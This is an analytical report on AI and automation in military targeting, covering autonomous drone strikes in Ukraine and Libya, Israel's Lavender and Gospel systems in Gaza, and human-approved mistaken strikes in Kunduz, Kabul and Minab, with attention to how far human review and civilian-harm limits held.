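An army facing jamming can still leave the choice of target to a human pilot. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that jammers cannot block. Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived* gives their range as up to 30 km. The cable adds weight and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

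### How well the guidance works

The most useful performance figures concern drones that follow a target a person has chosen. *Engines of war* cites CSIS estimates that automatic guidance can take over at 2 km or more from the target and raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. Similarly, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government but does not speak for a manufacturer.

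A hit rate measures how often drones reach their targets, even if those targets were wrongly chosen. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot credits AI guidance for a strike 20 km away on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. Jamming can also prevent crews from confirming what they hit. The company with 15,000 sales acknowledged this and identified three tanks that its software had definitely helped to destroy.

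There is much less evidence on how well software recognises targets by itself. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, but this was in a demonstration on a computer, and the scores were lower for vehicles in the background. An anonymous officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same outlet that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. Snow can make recognition less reliable if the training data included too little of it, and Russian crews have repainted aircraft and covered them with tyres to make them harder to recognise.

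A false match can kill civilians or the attacker's own soldiers, whereas the attacker loses only a drone if it misses a tank. Neither the founder nor the officer gave a rate for false matches, the figure a commander would most need before letting a drone choose a target.

### Have drones chosen their own targets in combat?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. A year later there was good, though incomplete, evidence that a Russian drone was an exception.

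On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials consider the drone autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Officials said the unencrypted computer in the drone that struck the city held terrain images and code showing what kinds of target the software was trained to attack.

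The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone, which is also true of a missile flying to fixed coordinates. The code is much better evidence that the drone could select a target, but only the Ukrainian side has described it publicly. Reporters saw two other wrecks, and their article did not show the fatal one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its product. In the same article, Bondar calls the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

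If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the petrol station and left the software to find a propane tank there. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and crashed into a wall before reaching a tank. The deaths seem to have resulted from poor navigation rather than from software mistaking people for a tank. A pilot might have cleared the building, or seen the civilians and turned away. But people decided before launch to send explosives to a city petrol station, where they could expect customers to be present.

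The strike was part of a larger campaign. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that conventional drone detectors might not give early warning of them. In December, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported a strike on Kyiv by drones with autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can now find, select and attack targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. But the drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their targets, since autonomous guidance can also mean navigating to a fixed point.

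The evidence for a Ukrainian case is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, says that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with their communications cut, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, acknowledges in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. But a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently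 in Russian-annexed Crimea.

Most drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine still depend on people to choose targets. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Claims about the first autonomous killing go back to the fighting in Libya in 2020. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, described attacks there on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons involved and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. It wrote that such weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

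Many news outlets reported this as the first time a drone had killed people autonomously. The panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, but it did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected the target itself, or anyone killed that way. It published no flight records or software settings that could have settled the question. Operators can fly the Kargu-2 by remote control, and its manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to choose the target. The report is therefore little more than evidence that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was present in a war.

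### The military case and the objections

Advocates also cite benefits other than resistance to jamming. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once, a great advantage for an army short of soldiers. Crews could also launch from farther away, which would help protect them from Russian units that hunt drone pilots. However, closely supervising a large swarm would take so many people that the swarm would no longer reduce the number of soldiers needed.

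The case for autonomy is stronger in air defence. Yaroslav Azhniuk, chief executive of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, says in The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* that a computer detects and reacts to an incoming Shahed attack drone faster than a person can. UNITED24 Media reports that AI-assisted interceptor drones succeed up to 95% of the time. Neither source is independent. Few civilian objects over wartime Ukraine look or fly like a Shahed, so a false match is less likely than on a road. But Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planned battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that still needs people for the last step.

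The need for onboard target selection is harder to show for attacks on ground targets. Much of the jamming problem can be solved by having the drone follow a truck that the pilot has marked, or by controlling it through a cable. The case for onboard selection is strongest where jamming starts before the pilot can see anything and the target is beyond the reach of a cable. In those conditions, the crew also know least about what the drone will find.

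Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises the main legal objection in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026). Once a jammer cuts the link, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch, when they chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. International criminal law requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for a death that was unforeseeable. Others answer that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible, including for the precautions. That answer is convincing for the petrol station, where the danger to civilians was obvious at launch, but less so if a drone leaves an empty military road and attacks a farm because of a fault the crew had no reason to expect.

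Investigators may also be unable to find out what happened. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no data link may leave no operator logs or video, and the explosion usually destroys whatever was on board. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned about the targeting software because some drones failed to explode and one computer was not encrypted. A force could reduce the problem by keeping a copy of every mission file, including the search area, time limit, target types, recognition threshold and software version. These records would show what the crew authorised but not what the drone's sensors detected.

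### Limits that keep the earlier decision valid

A decision made before launch stays valid only while its assumptions about the area hold. Limits help by reducing the number of things that can prove them wrong. A rough calculation shows how they combine:

E = r × A × t

Here A is the search area in square kilometres and t is the time in hours since anyone last checked it. The rate r is the number of civilian objects entering each square kilometre per hour that the software would misidentify as targets. E is the expected number of these objects that have entered the area since the check.

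Suppose one lorry that looks like an army truck enters each square kilometre every ten hours, so that r is 0.1. A drone that searches 1 km² for six minutes gives an E of 0.01, or one lookalike in a hundred flights. A drone that searches 20 km² for two hours gives an E of 4. The drone will not detect every lorry, and real traffic comes in bursts, but the comparison shows why the danger increases so quickly when a force relaxes the limits on both area and time.

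Limits on target type reduce r more for mobile missile launchers, which hardly any civilian objects resemble, than for trucks, which are common in civilian traffic. Long waits can cancel the benefit of a small area. Both sides in Ukraine use "sleeping" drones that sit on the ground for hours until a target appears. These drones resemble mines with cameras if software makes the final choice.

The formula counts only new arrivals, so it assumes that the crew had already checked the area properly. Tight limits on area and target type cannot correct a bad decision to attack. At Zaporizhzhia, the target area was small and the target category, propane tanks, was narrow, but people were already there.

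The limits also have to work when the drone's information is unreliable. Snow on the ground may disrupt the comparison with stored images, and a drone with a wrong position estimate can leave the permitted area without detecting the error. A safer design would disarm the weapon whenever its position estimate became too uncertain. A timer like those in self-deactivating mines would be a useful backup because it needs no radio link or map.

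## How Israel changed target approval in Gaza

By all accounts, people approved the targets that Israel bombed in Gaza. But after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted some 240 on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) changed how it found targets, how much its officers had to check and how many civilians a strike could put at risk. Software made it possible to find targets much faster. Commanders reportedly ordered looser checks and looser limits on the risk to civilians.

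### Approval before the war

Israeli intelligence kept a "target bank", a list of tunnels, homes and other sites linked to Hamas, with exact coordinates. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post reported that an analyst needed at least two independent sources to add a target and had to keep the information current, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza.

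Bombing a particular person at home took more work. *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, reports that the IDF used the term "human target" for senior operatives whom its forces were allowed to kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check evidence of the person's rank, find the address and establish when the person was there. Staff could do this for a few dozen names.

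The magazine's sources say that after 7 October the IDF made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever their rank. The IDF had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were, so it turned to software from Unit 8200, its signals intelligence service. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had argued in a book published under a pen name that people were a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, although he wrote that humans would still make the decision to attack.

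### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) distinguishes between a tool that rates people (Lavender), one that lists buildings and other structures (the Gospel) and one meant to detect when a target is in a particular place (Where's Daddy?). A fourth tool tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza.

Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to find people who resemble known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. +972 Magazine reports that it rates each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. According to the Washington Post, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise someone's rating, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. Officers choose the rating at which someone becomes a potential target.

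The magazine's sources also said that Lavender tended to mistakenly flag police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Some of these errors may have come from the training data. One source who worked with the data science team said the data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, so the model would have learned to pick out people who communicate like civil servants.

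The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, uses intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks to propose the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that militants used to hide where they had dug to bury a rocket. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. But in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in late 2023, a former intelligence officer said that the person checking a target "need not spend a lot of time" on it. According to the same investigation, the Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants.

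The software for targeting people and the software for targeting buildings are not entirely separate. The Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that receives estimates from other algorithms, so a house may be on its list because of a resident's score.

Officers enter the names of people they have already marked as targets into Where's Daddy?, software that tracks those people and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. +972 Magazine reports that officers sometimes did not verify the information in real time, and that aircraft bombed houses when the target was not inside. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

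A strike could kill the wrong people even if Lavender had correctly identified a man as a militant. Residents of Gaza often changed phones during the war or passed them on. If the man's brother now had his phone, the IDF might bomb the brother's house.

### The sample and the general approval

According to +972 Magazine, officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas about 90% of the time. The IDF then gave general approval to use the lists. After that, the magazine's sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order and did not need to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

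Several hundred is a reasonable sample size. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the true accuracy would probably lie between 86% and 93%. But they applied the result to people the sample did not represent. Four sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said this was the peak, and that the number changed with the rating officers required. Officers lowered the required rating on days without enough targets.

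Accuracy usually falls when the required rating is lowered. Suppose that 20,000 people passed the original threshold, 90% of them militants, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 people, 70% of them militants. The list of 37,000 would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%, compared with 3,700 if the original 10% error rate had held. The sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran ministries and a police force as well as an armed wing, and did not test whether the IDF had the right phone or house.

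B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The IDF assumed that any woman on the list was an error, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. A policeman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake would pass this check, and so would a son carrying his father's phone. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". On his account, the reviews failed three of the conditions for meaningful control: knowledge, time and authority to refuse.

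Some of the sources defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. B.'s argument about who should do the first sorting is a serious one, since grief and anger could distort a person's judgment too. But it does not explain why nobody checked for errors that officers already knew the software made, such as missing that a phone had changed hands.

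The Washington Post gives a wider range of review times, from three minutes to five hours, and says that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war. Split among 300 soldiers, 37,000 reviews would take each soldier about six hours at three minutes per review, and more than 600 hours at five hours per review. If staff reviewed the whole list in the first weeks, most reviews must have been close to the short end of the range.

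The newspaper also reported that analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and that the IDF reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

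It is unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that it happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with a general approval that came about two weeks into the war, or with another source's statement that the tracking list grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later.

### How many civilians a strike could put at risk

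Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. According to B., the limit was 15 in the first week, dropped to five and then rose again. The IDF several times approved strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

A New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024 traced the higher limit to an order. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* relays the investigation's finding that, immediately after the attack, the IDF let mid-ranking officers order strikes on many kinds of military target even if as many as 20 civilians might die. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) gives the previous limits as zero to five civilians. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers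 of that rank had never had so much discretion before.

The order changed how many civilians a strike could put at risk and the rank needed to accept that risk. By comparison, a US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

The Jerusalem Post also reports that the order allowed the IDF to attack militants at home with their families, whereas it had previously targeted them only when they were alone outside. This overstates the change. According to +972 Magazine, 606 of the Palestinians killed in the 2014 war belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed. The larger change was that the IDF now attacked junior militants at home too.

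An officer authorized to risk 20 lives could still decide that killing one foot soldier did not justify risking three, so the limit did not in itself abolish the proportionality rule. But one of +972 Magazine's sources, an officer in a target operations room, said that in practice nobody made that judgment and that the principle of proportionality "did not exist". To check his claim, investigators would need to know how often officers refused strikes that fell within the limit, which the text of an order would not show.

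The limit also applied to the predicted number of civilian deaths. Israel Hayom reports that the IDF estimated the number of civilians with statistical models of mobile phone use, instead of the detailed surveillance it had used in earlier campaigns. The Washington Post describes software that combined phone signals with automated analysis of drone footage. Such a model can miss small children and anyone whose phone battery is flat, so a strike within the limit could kill far more than 20 people.

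The IDF also removed a separate limit on the total number of civilians that strikes could put at risk each day, according to Dawn's report on the New York Times findings. This made the increase in targets more dangerous, because no other reported rule capped the daily total. The IDF said it had hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 war. With three times as many strikes and a per-strike limit four times as high, the number of civilians the rules allowed the IDF to put at risk each day would rise about twelvefold. That figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of deaths.

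The IDF also gave fewer warnings. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that where there was an enemy, it no longer used "roof knocking", a small warning strike on a building.

### The military's account

The IDF rejects much of this. In April 2024, it told the Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender, that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate.

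According to IDF (2024), a statement that the military last updated on 19 October 2026, a binding directive requires a trained and authorised analyst to identify every target. The target must be a military objective, a member of an organised armed group or a person taking a direct part in hostilities. The analyst may consider a suggestion from Habsora, but must examine the sources behind it and any other relevant information. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Neither Habsora nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate the system is.

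An operational commander, not intelligence staff, decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian, policy and military advice. For each strike, staff must take feasible precautions and weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm. The IDF says its procedures do not permit strikes by category without this individual assessment. It describes Lavender as a regularly updated and verified database and says both tools reduce errors by making relevant intelligence easier for analysts to find. The IDF does not mention Where's Daddy? in the statement.

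In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that Hamas operates from homes, schools and hospitals and uses civilians as human shields. The IDF also said that it does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm, and that commanders must judge this by what they know beforehand, not by the result. It added that most of its munitions were precision-guided, that trained pilots could also drop unguided bombs accurately, and that it investigates exceptional incidents.

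UPI (2024) questioned the distinction between a database of militants and a list of targets, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. The distinction makes sense if an analyst checks each person before a strike, but if the only check is the person's sex, the database becomes a target list in practice.

### Which claims have support

Much of the disagreement arises because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the anonymous officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent, because in both, software examines the data first. They differ on whether anyone properly analysed the software's output before passing it on. A 20-second check would break the directive as the IDF describes it, and an officer could have broken it without permission. But +972's sources say the army authorised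 such brief checks, which contradicts the IDF's account. The IDF has not published the directive, and its statement describes the regulations "in force" without specifying which version applied in October 2023.

Parts of the IDF's denial conflict with what its officers have said. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff rank the results and set a threshold, that people make the final decision, and that the system had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He did not call the system Lavender, but his description is very close to the kind of prediction that the IDF later denied using. On 2 November 2023 the IDF also announced that Habsora used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace".

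| Change | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes targets much faster | Technology | Kochavi on the record; IDF announcement; anonymous sources |
| Phone-based models estimate the civilians present | Technology | New York Times, as Israel Hayom reports; anonymous sources in The Washington Post |
| One human source, not two, confirms a Lavender prediction | Checking | Two anonymous people in The Washington Post |
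| Officers check only that the target is male | Checking | Anonymous sources in +972 Magazine and The Washington Post; IDF denies it |
| Junior militants become targets at home | Permitted harm | Anonymous sources in +972 Magazine |
| Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians | Permitted harm | New York Times, as Reuters reports; similar figures in +972 Magazine |
| No daily limit on civilians at risk | Permitted harm | New York Times, as Dawn reports |
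| Fewer warning strikes | Permitted harm | Tishler on the record |

The strongest evidence is for looser limits on civilian harm. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct 7 fueling high death toll* reports that the IDF acknowledged to the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but insisted that it had acted lawfully. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the number of civilian deaths permitted was about 15 for one low-level member of Hamas. The New York Times finding supports +972's figures for permitted deaths, but not its account of how officers used Lavender, because the order the Times reported covered military targets in general.

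Reports of strikes are consistent with these limits but do not prove them. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, says in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that the New York Times used Airwars' record of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* found that more than nine in ten of the women and children whose deaths it recorded in October 2023 died in residential buildings. Neither finding shows which software proposed a target or who approved it.

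The claims about checking have less support. The 90% result and the general approval come only from anonymous sources, and the 20-second figure rests largely on B. The Washington Post independently reported that officers sometimes checked only the target's sex, but the Post and +972 Magazine both keep their sources anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both. The reporter Yuval Abraham said in +972 Magazine's December 2025 podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he needs at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, and often has four or five.

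The later approvals that the IDF describes may also have been a weaker check than they sound. According to The Washington Post, the daily reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. A commander reading such a report would have had no particular reason to question a Lavender result.

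### New evidence in 2025 and 2026

Sylvia (2025) argues that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to make it more precise. The reported numbers support this for the early campaign. But Sylvia notes that the IDF had not let outsiders examine its systems, so nobody could establish exactly what the systems did. *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), by the Belgian peace research institute GRIP, compares the number of targets in the 2021 and 2023 campaigns. The comparison shows how much the bombing grew, but not how much of the growth was due to software.

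The +972 Magazine podcast also cites an internal Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. This is broadly consistent with an IDF estimate from late 2023 that 1,000 to 3,000 militants had been killed, when the reported death toll was about 15,000. Both figures include people killed in other kinds of attack, so neither measures Lavender's error rate. Abraham said on the podcast that, apart from the civilian limit, checking a target's sex remained the only supervision for "many, many months". That is much longer than one of his sources had suggested in 2024.

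According to The Washington Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. Decision logs could help answer that question. In the October 2026 version of its statement, the IDF repeats that a human analyst must assess every target, but does not say how long those assessments took in 2023 or how many suggestions analysts rejected.

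## Strikes that people approved on false information: Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

The US military has published far more about some of its own mistaken strikes than Israel has about its target approvals in Gaza. Its investigations of a 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz and a 2021 attack on a car in Kabul reconstruct what people knew at each stage. In both cases people chose the target, watched it and gave the order to fire, although information available to them should have stopped them. A third strike destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed about three times as many people as the other two together. The Pentagon investigated that strike too, but by late October it had not released the findings.

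### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, which circles its target while firing, attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead: 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers.

The crew thought they were firing at Taliban fighters in another building. Afghan special forces were trying to retake the city and planned to clear an intelligence headquarters about 400 metres from the hospital, with American air support. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November.

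According to Campbell, the gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry, without their usual briefing or the no-strike list, which included the hospital. The aircraft's electronic systems then failed, so the crew could not send video to headquarters. They believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved several miles away, where their targeting sensors were less accurate. The American commander on the ground gave them the right coordinates for the target, but from that distance the aircraft's system pointed to an empty field. The crew looked nearby for a large building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. From where he was, the commander could see neither the hospital nor the intended target.

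When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. About a minute before firing, they radioed its coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the no-strike list, and MSF had sent the US military the hospital's position again four days earlier. Nobody noticed that the coordinates matched. This was the easiest check that night, and a simple program could have done it, because it required no judgment about what was happening inside the building.

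MSF telephoned Bagram 12 minutes after the firing began. Staff there took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. They had a working radio throughout, so they could have halted the attack if they had understood sooner.

In its full report, published in April 2016, the military concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but had not committed a war crime because they did not know the building was a hospital. MSF called for an independent inquiry. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and nobody faced criminal charges. Commanders retrained forces in Afghanistan on the rules for strikes and told crews to load the no-strike list before take-off.

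### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the regional branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack.

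Analysts had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and they followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours after it stopped at a place they associated with the group. They watched men load containers into it and concluded that they held explosives. Reporters later found that the containers held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul strike and reported in November 2021. He blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, confirmation bias can arise without a machine. He found no breach of the law of war. He also found that the drone's video showed a child at the courtyard two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily miss it.

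The team had hours to decide, live video and the power to hold fire. But it had no one from outside the group to ask whether this was the right Corolla and what an aid worker's day would look like from the air. Watching for longer would probably not have helped, because each new stop gave the analysts more to misread. Said recommended better information sharing, a review of how crews check for civilians, and a "red team" whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

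The assessment after the strike failed in the same way. Officials first cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Investigators later thought a gas tank had probably caused the second explosion. US Central Command, which ran American operations in Afghanistan, admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had identified the dead.

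The Pentagon punished nobody, but in 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a department-wide plan to reduce civilian harm. It called for red teams in targeting, staff who study where civilians live and gather, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the commands. The department had therefore adopted the remedy for a case like Kabul, at least on paper, before the war with Iran began.

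### The dead in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the morning of 28 February from survivors' accounts and Iranian reports. Teachers had just learned that war had begun and were sending pupils home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. The first missile hit at about 11:16 or 11:20, and a second followed. One surviving teacher said the strikes were less than a minute apart, while a doctor described staff moving children into the prayer room between them.

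The published death tolls differ, mostly because they were published at different times. Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Some accounts of its figures, such as Egypt Independent's, give 168 children and 14 adults, which would total 182. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and counts at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also gives 157 dead, including 123 children. American lawmakers have continued to cite a reported 175.

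The figures of 156 and 157 deserve the most weight because investigators compiled them from names. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may explain why the early totals were higher.

### Who fired the missiles

On 7 March President Donald Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". ProPublica reports that over the next few days the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments of one. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Trump then suggested that Iran might have some too, but no US official has produced evidence for this, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried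 by The Business Standard.

Michigan Public (2026), citing an unnamed US official, reported in March that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun, with interviews of everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike. Another official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). In late June Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us".

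The UN mission's September report contains the most detailed official finding made public. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The mission rejected the idea that a missile had gone astray or that the school had suffered incidental damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The report is not binding, and the United States had not answered the mission's June requests for information and meetings.

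When a missile lands where it was aimed, the mistake was probably in choosing the target. That does not establish whether the people who chose this target knew it was a school. Nearly all the reporting on the American investigation suggests that they thought it was part of a military base.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The school stands beside the IRGC compound, and its building appears to have once been part of it. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, and in 2022 new walls cut off the building that is now a clinic. By the day of the strike, evidence that the site had changed had been visible in satellite images for about ten years. The school also had a website and had been visible online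 for years.

The US military apparently had not updated its records. In a letter to the Pentagon about the strike, three Democratic members of Congress cited a New York Times report that the preliminary investigation attributed the strike to outdated targeting data (Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that includes the school, as one would expect if planners had treated the whole complex as one base and assigned missiles to its buildings.

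A target with an outdated label like this can pass several checks at once, because the coordinates are accurate, the target matches the record, and planners estimate civilian harm on the assumption that the building houses troops. The 28th was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, but planners would have had reason to consider that only if they knew there was a school.

Two accounts suggest that the military already had the information it needed to correct the record. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports their view that this contributed directly to the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands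 of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes flaws in two target databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees, MIDB and its delayed replacement, MARS.

If these accounts are right, planners needed to act on an alert or read a note, rather than collect new information as they would for an ordinary intelligence gap.

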